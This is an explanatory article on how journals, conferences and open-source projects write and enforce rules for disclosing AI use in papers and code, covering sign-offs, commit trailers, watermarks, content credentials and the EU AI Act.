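# Disclosure and provenance rules for AI-assisted papers and code: how they form, spread and are enforced

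## How papers and patches are submitted, checked and signed

Disclosure and provenance rules govern whether contributors may use artificial intelligence to produce scientific papers or software, and what they must declare about that use. Journals, conferences and preprint servers have written such rules since 2023, soon after chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute, began to do the same in 2024. A disclosure is a contributor's own statement of AI use. A provenance record is evidence of how the work was made, such as a log, tag or signature kept with it. A "contribution" here means any paper, peer review, code change or bug report that someone submits for others to check.

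Publishing and open-source software already had procedures for deciding what to accept and from whom, and the AI rules sit on top of them.

### From manuscript to publication

At a journal, the corresponding author deals with the editors for all the authors and uploads the manuscript with declarations on, for example, ethics approval and competing interests. An editor reads it first and can reject it immediately (desk rejection). Otherwise the editor sends it to reviewers, usually two or three unpaid specialists, who report on its faults. The editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes, and a manuscript may go through several rounds of this. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks the corresponding author to stay available after publication for critiques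 and requests for data.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through annual conferences, which judge all submissions in one batch after a single deadline. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, does much of this in public. For its 2027 meeting, authors first submit an abstract, which reviewers use to bid on papers to review, and then a paper of at most nine pages plus a compulsory statement on AI use. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't see each other's names, and organisers reject without review any paper that reveals its authors or is too long. As first scheduled, reviews appear online about six weeks after the deadline. Authors then have two weeks to respond and revise in public, and reviewers have three more weeks to confer in private. After the decision, ICLR publishes the authors' names for every submission, including rejected and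 withdrawn ones.

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), an area chair oversees the review of a group of papers. The chair checks that each paper has four qualified reviewers, secures at least three good-quality reviews, recruits emergency substitutes for reviewers who go missing, guides the discussion, and writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection.

Conferences get many of their reviewers by requiring authors to review. At ICLR, one author of every submission must register to review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, extended the duty to all authors in its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025), with desk rejection as the penalty for not complying. Organisers can therefore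 punish misconduct in reviewing by rejecting the reviewer's own paper, a sanction journals mostly lack. In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers over AI use in their authors' reviews (Library Learning Space, 2026).

Many authors also post the manuscript on a preprint server such as arXiv, where moderators screen it briefly but don't review it in depth. ICLR and ICML allow this during review. One manuscript can therefore fall under the rules of a preprint server, a conference and later a journal, and people may read and cite a version that no reviewer has checked.

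### From patch to release

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, an archive that holds every change (a "commit") with its author, date and written description. On GitHub, the largest host, a contributor copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the original. Automated tests usually run immediately. Maintainers, the people who decide what code enters the project, then read the change, ask questions, request edits, and merge or close it. Merged changes reach users in the next release.

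The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, handles submission and review by email. According to the kernel documentation, a contributor finds out who maintains the relevant code, prepares a patch against that maintainer's own copy, and describes the underlying problem well enough to convince a reviewer that it exists, whether the patch is a one-line fix or 5,000 lines of new feature. Accepted patches pass through several layers of maintainers to the mainline, the official version kept by Linus Torvalds, who started the project. The description of a patch ends in commit trailers, lines in a fixed format that software can search. The best known is "Signed-off-by". The kernel's tag for AI assistance, which the project adopted in early 2026 and decided in October to drop, was also a trailer.

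Differences between code review and paper review shape the AI rules. A maintainer can see which account sent a patch, look up its history and block it, while a conference reviewer does not know who wrote the paper. Accepting a paper also largely ends the work on it, but somebody has to repair accepted code for as long as the project ships it, so a change that its author cannot explain is a liability even if it works today.

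### What a signature promises

ICMJE requires every author to meet four conditions: a substantial contribution to the design or the data, a part in drafting or critically revising the text, approval of the final version, and agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work. It excludes AI under the last condition, reasoning that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors are responsible for whatever the chatbot produced. ICMJE (2026) kept this rule when it added a section on AI to its recommendations in January.

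A signature on code promises something narrower. The sign-off dates from 2004, a year after the software company SCO sued IBM with the claim that code it owned had ended up in Linux. Torvalds, in *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches*, explained that it was meant to improve tracking of who did what as patches passed from one maintainer to the next. By adding a line with a name and email address, the contributor agrees to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, and so certifies one of three things:

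- the contributor created the work, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence; or
- the work builds on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, carries a suitable licence; or
- somebody else who made the same certification handed it over, and the contributor has not changed it.

In the last clause of the *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, which OfflineIMAP and many other projects reproduce, contributors also consent to a permanent public record of their contribution. According to the Linux Foundation, code without a proper sign-off cannot be merged into the mainline kernel.

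The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works or whether the signer understands it. Kernel developers debated this gap in the summer of 2025, as Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. Steve Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Sasha Levin, who had submitted a patch written by a language model, argued that the sign-off already settles the copyright question, since the human who sends the patch vouches for it. Corbet doubted that this would reassure maintainers much. A person who submits a model's output can't tell any better than the maintainer whether it reproduces somebody's protected code, so the signature moves the legal risk to the signer without reducing it.

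### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

Both systems depend on reviewers and maintainers, many of them volunteers, who give their attention because they expect the contributor to have already put in effort. How a submission looked used to be fair evidence of that effort, because somebody who had written a tidy patch with tests had probably thought about the problem. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a study of 281 AI policies from open-source projects, argue that coding agents (AI systems that write, run and submit code with little human direction) strain three assumptions: that a human author understands the patch, that somebody can vouch for its authorship, and that the contributor has done enough work to justify the reviewer's.

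With AI tools, a contributor can now produce a tidy patch without thinking it through. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected maintainers' complaints from 67 prominent projects. Maintainers of the security tool Metasploit described AI-assisted submissions that were neatly formatted and "did nothing it said it did". A member of the steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted a 19,000-line pull request made with the coding agent Claude Code, and more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. Papers have the same problem. In ICLR's explanation of its submission policies, the ICLR 2027 chairs described "paper-shaped objects" from people who cannot verify the claims in them. The chairs wrote that checking whether a paper's evidence supports its claims is mostly objective but can still take a huge amount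 of work.

Submissions to ACL Rolling Review grew faster than its reviewing capacity between January and May 2026, rising from 10,518 to 17,087 (*An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, 2026). Its reviewers increased from 8,633 to 10,636 and its area chairs from 1,415 to 1,424, so the average area chair went from about seven papers to twelve. ICLR received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026. For the 2026 meeting, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, more than four each. The only figure for 2027 is unofficial. The researcher Hiemstra (2026) put submissions at about 60,000 in a social media post.

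It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Submissions to NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The ICLR chairs accept that much of their field's growth came before AI tools could do real research work. ACL Rolling Review's editors described a flood of properly formatted papers written in good faith, rather than junk, by a community "simply too productive" for its reviewers. AI seems to have made an existing shortage of reviewers worse, but these counts can't separate its effect from the growth of the field.

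Organisers have mostly declined to let AI do the checking, or have allowed it only in part. ICML bars area chairs from using generative AI in their work. It offers two regimes for reviewers, which leimao summarises in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*: one prohibits language models, and the other lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The ICLR chairs gave a reason for such restraint when they wrote that researchers should never give up deciding whether a result is understandable and important. Expert time is scarce partly because organisers insist that experts do this work.

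### Process, product and person

A rule can address whether and how the contributor used AI, whether the work is sound, or who is responsible for it.

Disclosure rules concern how a paper or patch was made. Spec Kit, a GitHub toolkit for planning software, asks contributors to declare "any kind of AI assistance", and its maintainers explain that without the declaration they cannot tell how much scrutiny to apply. Such a rule takes reviewers almost no effort, but it depends on contributors being honest, since a finished text or patch seldom contains proof of the tool used to make it.

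Product rules apply to the submitted work, whatever tool was used to make it. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste an extract of their own test logs with each functional change, which shifts part of the checking back to them. ICML's area chairs look for citations to works that do not exist. Two such citations, or one plus other signs of careless AI use, are enough for a report to the programme chairs. Product rules tend to catch what is easy to check, because a search can expose a made-up citation in about a minute, while there is no similarly quick way to detect a flawed experiment.

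Person rules make a named human responsible for a submission, or limit what that human may submit. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, a database tool, treat "The AI generated it" as "never an acceptable answer" in review. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, and to one paper that lacks a co-author qualified to review. The chairs had some evidence for the second limit. About 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no such co-author, and organisers desk rejected a quarter of those and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. Yet many of these papers were excellent, and the chairs conceded that the limit will hurt some good researchers and tempt established ones to put their names on work they did not do.

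Most projects mix these aims. The most common combination in the policies Hora and colleagues classified covered code contributions, human involvement, disclosure and accountability.

### How a rule spreads

Disclosure and provenance rules spread through authority, copying between peers, and defaults built into tools. Authority is the simplest case. Programme chairs can reject a paper and kernel maintainers can refuse a patch, so contributors comply or go elsewhere. ICMJE has less power because its recommendations bind authors only when a journal's editors choose to adopt them.

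In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble one another: coercion by bodies they depend on, imitation when they are unsure what to do, and shared professional standards. ICMJE influences journals mostly through professional standards. Much of the other influence on AI rules comes from imitation under uncertainty. For example, ICML's test for fabricated references follows guidance that ICLR wrote for its 2026 meeting. Yang and colleagues started with 37 projects that had AI rules and found 30 more by following links in the discussions that produced those rules. The links show that maintainers read one another's policies, but not how common copying is, because a search that follows links misses projects that wrote their rules alone.

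A written rule may still fail to become a habit. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule, provided they expect others to follow it and believe others think they ought to. A contributor who suspects that everyone else uses AI without saying so has little reason to declare their own use, whatever the policy. Mark Brown raised a similar worry in the kernel debate, where he expected some submitters to use the tools quietly regardless of the rules.

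Defaults work without any such expectation, because the tool acts before the contributor has decided anything. Git, the program most projects use to record changes, has long had an option that adds the sign-off line automatically. Some coding agents now add a "Co-authored-by" trailer naming the AI to each commit unless the user turns it off, so people may disclose AI use without ever having read a disclosure rule. But the maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, accept AI-assisted code and tell contributors to delete the AI's co-author line and take ownership of every line.

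## What disclosure rules ask for and what provenance records can show

A disclosure rule specifies which uses of AI a contributor must declare. It may also specify what details to give, where to put them and who is supposed to read them, but few rules cover all of this. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) checked the policies of the four main computing societies (AAAI, ACL, ACM and IEEE) and found that none specified which details a statement must contain.

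### The wording of current rules

The policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has the widest reach in computing. Of the 65 conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, 21 link to it, mention it or quote it. Under the policy, AI-generated content is "permitted but must be fully disclosed in the Work", and authors who are unsure should disclose. ACM offers a sample sentence for the acknowledgements that covers text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations together. An author who copied it would comply, but readers would learn only that AI might have been used for any part of the paper.

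*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) reviewed the policies of 11 large publishers and found that authors typically have to declare AI-generated text, code, tables, figures or ideas, but not help with grammar, style or basic editing. Publishers that require a statement commonly ask for the tool and its version, the parts of the work it affected, and what it did there. The statement may go in a separate declaration, the methods section or the acknowledgements, and some publishers let authors choose. In 2025, NeurIPS also exempted grammar checks but required authors to describe any AI tool that formed part of their method.

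For its 2026 meeting, ICLR's rule was that "Any use of an LLM must be disclosed", with no exception for editing. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to declare AI use for twelve tasks, including generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs, translating and interpreting results. It only recommends declaring AI use for another sixteen, including drafting parts of the paper, improving its readability and formatting references. The statement goes in both the paper and the submission form. ICLR's template also has authors list which of the twelve tasks they did not use AI for, describe how they checked its output, and accept responsibility for the result.

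Software projects write shorter rules, and these vary more. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, collected 118 AI policies from popular GitHub projects, about half of which require disclosure. Ghostty, a terminal program, has a strict rule that covers "All AI usage in any form" and requires contributors to name the tool and say how much it helped. Google's Benchmark, a library for timing C++ code, requires contributors to declare all AI usage in both the pull request description and the commit message. The commit message matters because it is included in every copy of the repository, while the pull request description stays on the hosting site. ClickHouse, a database, does not require disclosure and treats AI as a normal developer's tool, like a keyboard or an operating system.

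PicoClaw, an open-source AI assistant, uses a scale. Every pull request must carry one of three labels, which contributors select in a section of the project's template:

- Fully AI-generated: AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- Mostly AI-generated: AI produced a draft, and the contributor modified it significantly.
- Mostly human-written: the contributor led, and AI "provided suggestions or none at all".

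Everyone must choose a label, so nobody has to decide whether their use of AI was big enough to mention. But the lowest label covers both patches written with no AI and patches for which AI suggested the approach. The labels also describe only who wrote the code, and a reviewer may care more about who worked out what was wrong.

Rules also differ in whom the statement is for. Electron, a framework for desktop applications, encourages disclosure to make code review more productive, and its policy states that disclosure "is not used to police tool usage". ICLR hopes that the statements will inform the research community about how AI is changing its work. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a statement in the paper for readers and a field in the submission checklist for reviewers and area chairs. Because declaring AI translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not an author's first language,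 which could expose the author to bias, they suggest hiding declarations of language help until review is over.

### Why the trigger is hard to draw

A rule that requires disclosing any use of AI is the easiest to state, but it covers even spell-checkers that use a language model, so nearly everyone has to make the declaration and readers learn little from it. With narrower rules, people disagree about which uses should be disclosed.

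Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Each task had three versions: the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely, the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, or human involvement was unstated. The overall average was 2.95, close to the midpoint. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, compared with 2.96 for writing or editing code and 2.46 for finding literature. Most writing tasks scored near the bottom.

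Loose supervision raised the ratings by 0.49 on average and close supervision lowered them by 0.44. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose making disclosure compulsory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended between 2.5 and 3.5, and optional below that. Only synthetic data, hypotheses and theoretical models reach the compulsory threshold. Translation scores 3.31, but the average shifts would raise a loosely supervised translation to about 3.8 and lower a closely supervised hypothesis to about 3.1. This is a problem for any rule that consists of a list of tasks, because whether a task meets the threshold can depend on how closely the author supervised it, which only the author knows.

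The survey is a limited basis for policy because its respondents were volunteers from one field, recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, and people with strong views on disclosure were probably more likely to answer. ICLR's 2027 template still follows the one in the study almost word for word, but its compulsory list is much longer. The longer list is ambiguous because "implement methods" is compulsory and "create or edit software code" is only recommended, yet having a coding agent program a paper's new method fits both descriptions.

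Open-source projects that want to require disclosure in fewer cases tend to add a qualifying word or phrase. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, asks whether "a significant portion" of the code is AI-generated. Hugo, a website generator, uses "substantial", and Oh My Zsh, a collection of command-line settings, uses "meaningfully". Hora and Robbes criticise such terms as vague. Another weakness of the Docusaurus and Hugo rules is that they measure the amount of AI-generated code, which is zero if an AI system finds a security hole and a person types the one-line repair.

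Research ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini instead propose defining the trigger by effect. They would require disclosure only where use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that it produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions or directly shapes the text. Disclosing the use of AI for editing or finding references would be left to the author's discretion. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) shows why this definition is hard to apply. A researcher who asks a model for candidate references, judges each one and also searches elsewhere has delegated a routine chore. If the researcher treats the same list as complete, the model's output determines which evidence is considered. A trigger that separated these two cases would reflect what readers care about, but it would rely on authors to notice and admit that they had trusted the model too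 much.

Many authors have not thought about what to disclose. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written an AI disclosure statement. One said of using AI to improve their language, "it would never cross my mind to declare that", and then remembered having used it to come up with paper titles. Another wanted "a clear threshold". The team built DAISY, an online form that covers six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and language editing. Authors rate the AI's help with each as none, low, medium or high, and can add which tools they used, what data they entered and what checks they made. The form turns the answers into a disclosure statement.

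In a test, 31 academics wrote disclosure statements about one of their own papers with and without DAISY. The DAISY statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. The academics preferred them if they could edit the wording, and were no less comfortable with the result. A more complete statement can still be wrong, because a form filled in at submission may prompt authors' memory but can't correct it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did creative tasks partly with AI and, a week later, often misremembered which ideas had been their own.

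### What each record proves

Records made during the work might be more reliable than disclosures if authors forget or aren't fully truthful. The table ranks six kinds of record from the weakest to the strongest evidence that AI took part, based on how hard each would be for a contributor to invent.

| Record | Who creates it | How it gets lost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text statement | The author, usually at submission | The author forgets, omits or plays down a use | Whether it is true |
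| Trailer typed by hand | The contributor, for each commit | Somebody rewrites or combines the commit descriptions | Whether it is true, and how much the tool did |
| Trailer added by the tool | The coding agent | The user switches it off, deletes it, or copies code out of a chat window | How much the tool did |
| Session log | The AI tool, as the work proceeds | The contributor deletes it or hands over only part | Work done in other tools, and whether the contributor understood the output |
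| Statistical watermark | The AI provider's model, as it chooses words | Somebody rewrites or paraphrases the text, or the passage is too short | Whether AI wrote the text or heavily edited it |
| Signed content credential | The AI provider's software, when it produces a file | Somebody converts, re-saves or screenshots the file | How much of the content came from AI |

The editors and reviewers in the DAISY sessions saw free-text statements as an honour system, and one worried that "used to improve grammar" could hide much more. Long, detailed statements can be unreliable too. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, including a promise of responsibility, word for word in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions that did not share authors.

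A commit trailer typed by hand also relies on the contributor's word, but it applies to one particular change. Electron's policy, for example, encourages contributors to add an "Assisted-By" line where AI tools "meaningfully assist". Linux kernel developers disagreed at length about the format of their trailer.

A commit trailer that the tool adds by default doesn't depend on the contributor's memory, but it is still ordinary text that anyone could have typed. ZeroClaw welcomes AI-assisted work but, like Requests, keeps AI attribution out of its commits, so a missing trailer there doesn't show that AI wasn't used. PicoClaw's guide has contributors "squash" minor clean-ups into a single commit, which can remove the trailer from one small clean-up or attach it to code that no AI touched.

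Session logs hold far more detail and can include the contributor's requests, the model's replies and the order of events. Some participants in the DAISY sessions proposed tools that would log AI use as it happened, or compare the logged exchanges with the finished manuscript. Others feared that logging would turn reflection into monitoring, and one wanted disclosure to remain a "trust space". Reviewers and maintainers also lack the time to read logs. Even a complete log records only the exchange between person and machine. Mirończuk's test is whether a contributor can understand, justify and defend each claim, and a contributor could accept a correct answer without being able to do any of these.

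ICLR uses a related kind of record in peer review to document the human's part. Reviewers write an initial self-report without AI, which the organisers may compare with the final review. They treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation, which can lead to rejection of the reviewer's own papers. In one respect this works better than a log, because reviewers submit the self-report before they know whether anyone will question the review.

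Statistical watermarks don't depend on the contributor's cooperation. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the one in its Claude models, which adapts a method from Google DeepMind. A language model writes one word at a time, and several words are often equally suitable, such as "grey" and "overcast" in a sentence about the weather. Normally a random number settles the choice. The watermark instead derives the randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

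Length matters because any single word could match by chance. As a simplified example, suppose the key gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1, so that ordinary text averages 0.5, while watermarked text averages 0.55. The standard error of an average over *n* free choices is 0.5/√*n*. With 100 choices that is 0.05, so ordinary text would score 0.55 or more by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 choices it is about 0.016, and that would happen less than one time in a thousand. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarks can harm the quality of shorter texts. Many pull request descriptions are shorter than that.

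For papers, the watermark happens to match the usual exemption for language editing fairly well. If an author has Claude correct only grammar and punctuation, too few words may change for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark because the model chose every word. Code carries a weak watermark because most of it has to be exact, although comments leave some room for choice. The main gap, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Each provider also has its own key, so a negative result for Claude doesn't rule out another model.

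Access to the detector is also limited. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the watermark detector as a private preview for groups such as regulators, media, independent researchers and educational organisations. It does not list publishers or open-source maintainers as examples, though some might qualify.

Signed content credentials are the hardest record to fake. When Claude produces a supported file, such as a PNG image, it attaches a small note with a cryptographic signature, in a format that camera manufacturers and photo-editing software also use. Anyone can check the note with free software, and forging one would require the signing key. The note is also very easy to lose, because a screenshot of the image doesn't include it. For papers and patches, the larger limitation is that the credential can accompany a figure file but not the plain text that makes up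 most of a paper's argument and nearly all of a patch.

### Whether EU law requires marks on papers or code

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The main duty falls on companies that provide AI systems, which must make generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine. Providers of generative systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*).

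In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) excluded source code, and comments that form an integral part of it, from the marking duty, reasoning that such text is for computers to execute. That reasoning fits open-source projects poorly, since a maintainer has to read the code before anyone runs it. A pull request description is prose for people, so the exclusion doesn't obviously cover it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes.

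The Act applies to papers indirectly. If an author has a model draft a section, the model's provider must mark that text, whatever the journal's policy. Standard editing is exempt. The author or employer rarely has to add a visible label. Scientific developments can count as matters of public interest, which can make a label necessary, but text is exempt if it has had human review and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of such review. The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after sign-off, so editors who put accepted papers through AI rewriting tools would need to be careful. The rules for preprints are less clear. Without peer review, whoever posts one would have to show that its substance was seriously checked in some other way, and spell-checking or a quick approval would not count.

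### One patch under four rules

Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file. A contributor asks a coding agent why, and the agent traces the crash to a missing check. The contributor writes the five-line check by hand, and the agent then writes sixty lines of tests and the pull request description. Four projects would ask different things of this contributor.

| Project | AI found the bug | AI wrote the tests | AI wrote the description |
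|---|---|---|---|
| Google Benchmark | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| PicoClaw | No level covers it | Choose a level, though none fits | No level covers it |
| Docusaurus | Nothing | Declare, if tests count as "your code" | Nothing |
| ClickHouse | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Google Benchmark requires the contributor to mention all three uses in both the description and the commit message. PicoClaw requires the contributor to choose between labels that each misdescribe part of the patch. "Mostly human-written" is true of the repair but not the tests, while "mostly AI-generated" implies that AI drafted the repair. Whether the contributor should disclose AI use at Docusaurus depends on whether tests count. If they do, AI wrote sixty of the sixty-five lines and the contributor should say so; otherwise, the AI's share is zero.

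A reviewer would probably most want to know that the agent diagnosed the crash. If it misread the cause, the contributor may have repaired the wrong thing, and the agent's tests could pass because they rest on the same mistake. Of the four projects, only Google Benchmark requires the contributor to disclose the agent's part in the diagnosis. Among the provenance records, a trailer would name the agent but not distinguish the tests from the repair. The sixty lines of tests would carry little watermark signal, and the description might be too short to carry a watermark. Only the session log would show that the agent found the bug, and none of the four rules requires the contributor to submit it.

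## How journals and conferences adopted their AI rules

Journals began writing rules on AI in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because a few researchers had listed the chatbot as an author. *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023), a Nature news story from that month, reports at least four such articles. Some of these submissions were probably experiments to test the limits of authorship, as *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, suggests. Editors responded within weeks, and much of their wording is still in use.

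### The first decisions

The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued recommendations on 20 January to help editors draft their own policies. *Chatbots, ChatGPT, and scholarly manuscripts*, which Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) wrote for the association's board, set out the position that only humans can be authors and that authors must take public responsibility for their work.

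Nature's publisher, Springer Nature, followed on 24 January with two rules. It would not accept a language model as a credited author, and it required researchers who used one to document this in the paper. Telangana Today's *ChatGPT can't be credited as an author on research paper* (2023) quotes Nature's reason: "any attribution of authorship carries with it accountability for the work", which software cannot take on.

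Science went further that same week. *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies* (Sankaran, 2023) reported that Science's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, barred text, figures, images and graphics made with any AI tool. He warned that a breach could count as misconduct on a par with plagiarism. The ban did not cover datasets that researchers had deliberately generated with AI for a study. *AI in Publishing*, a slide presentation by two of Science's editors, Vinson and Kmec, reproduces the rule, which also let editors explicitly permit other uses. Elsevier took a middle course and let authors use AI to improve a paper's readability and language, but not to interpret data or draw scientific conclusions.

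Journals outside the large Western publishers adopted AI rules almost as quickly. On 10 February the Jinan Journal, published by Jinan University in China, announced that it would reject submissions that listed an AI as a co-author. Contributors who had used AI tools would have to explain in detail how they used them and show proof of originality, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese academic journal bans listing AI chatbot as co-author* (2023).

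Three days later the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers on misconduct, took the same position on authorship. In addition to the argument about responsibility, COPE (2023) argued that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements because they are not legal entities.

ICMJE revised its recommendations in May 2023. EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023) lists authorship and peer reviewers' duties among the parts ICMJE changed to address AI. American Nurse reported that the new text called on journals to require authors to disclose whether they had used AI. WAME issued an expanded version of its own recommendations on 31 May.

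On 16 November 2023, Science lifted its ban after just under ten months. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported that authors could now use AI in their research or as a writing aid if they declared it, but still needed the editors' permission for AI-generated images. Thorp and Vinson said they had started with a very restrictive position while they watched how scientists responded. They said the new rule reflected policy changes at ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors. Science followed these bodies although they have no power over it.

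### Why authorship was easier to settle than disclosure

In WAME's May revision, *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) applied ICMJE's existing authorship conditions and concluded that a chatbot can neither give final approval to a paper nor be accountable for it. They added that in most jurisdictions an author must be a legal person. Whether a chatbot could be an author was also a yes-or-no question, editors could check compliance by reading the byline, and very few authors had anything to lose from a ban on listing chatbots. In *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, Purdy found that the policies he studied took a consistent position on authorship, but only Science's banned AI-generated text.

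The agreement was more practical than philosophical. Mirończuk discusses Levy's objection that very large collaborations often have no human who can answer for the whole paper either, so being unable to do so cannot by itself disqualify software from authorship. Mirończuk replies that authors need only be able to defend the claims in their own contribution, which a language model cannot do. This standard still excludes AI from authorship, but it is weaker than ICMJE's, which calls for every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

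Journals had no existing test for what authors should disclose, and the precedents conflicted. Medical journals asked authors to acknowledge people who had helped with the writing, but authors did not declare their spell-checkers, and a chatbot can do either job. WAME's revision therefore distinguished between simple word processing, generating ideas and text, and substantive research, but it set no clear boundary between polishing a paragraph and drafting one. The Scholarly Kitchen's guest post in March 2023 criticised publishers for focusing on the obscure issue of chatbot authors and neglecting the many other ways researchers would use the tools.

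The bodies that agreed about authorship adopted different disclosure rules. The table also includes the current policies in Springer Nature's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*.

| Body | Uses to declare | Where | Detail required |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, February 2023 | Writing, images, collecting or analysing data | Methods or similar section | Which tool, and how the author used it |
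| WAME, May 2023 (Zielinski and colleagues) | Drafting new text; analysis, reporting results, code | Acknowledgements for text; abstract and methods for the rest | Prompts; for analysis and code, also the tool, version, date and time |
| Science, November 2023 (Times Higher Education) | Use in the research, writing or presentation | Cover letter, acknowledgements and methods | Full prompt, tool and version |
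| Springer Nature, current | Use of a language model, except for AI-assisted copy editing | Methods or a suitable alternative | "Properly documented" |
| Royal Society, current | Any use | A statement in the published work | Which elements AI generated |

An author who used a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a finished manuscript would have to publish a statement saying so at the Royal Society but not at Springer Nature. WAME's request for prompts dates from a time when a researcher might ask a chatbot for one paragraph, whereas somebody who works with a coding agent for a month may have thousands of exchanges to report. ICMJE now asks for less. Under the section it added in January 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, users should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

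### From a few statements to thousands of journals

A few decisions reached most of the publishing industry quickly because its ownership is concentrated. According to Sankaran, Springer Nature published nearly 3,000 journals in early 2023 and Elsevier more than 2,500, so two companies could set AI rules for over 5,000 titles in the same month.

Smaller publishers and learned societies mostly took their rules from the umbrella bodies. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the society's publications committee adopted COPE's statement as its policy. The engineering society ASME, a COPE member, says in *Authorship and AI Tools* that it has implemented COPE's recommendations. The French publisher EDP Sciences announced that it was aligning with COPE. The healthcare publisher Longwoods adapted ICMJE's text in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*.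 A Ukrainian journal's *Policy on AI assisting tools* follows Springer Nature's policy almost sentence by sentence.

WAME invited its members to republish its recommendations, and nine journals did, including journals in the Philippines and Colombia. Three of the nine had a WAME board member among their editors or on their working committee, so personal ties probably helped.

The bodies also cited one another. WAME based its case against chatbot authors partly on ICMJE's criteria, and COPE announced that it was joining WAME and the JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's journals, in that position. EASE's *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors, refers editors to WAME, ICMJE and the publishers' association STM for guidance on authorship. Much of the agreement among these organisations therefore comes from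 the same few pages of text and isn't independent confirmation. Copying also passed on omissions. COPE's statement contains no threshold for disclosure, so a society that adopts it word for word doesn't have one either. Unlike most of the others, EASE also recommends that journals monitor whether authors follow the policy and publish regular reports on it.

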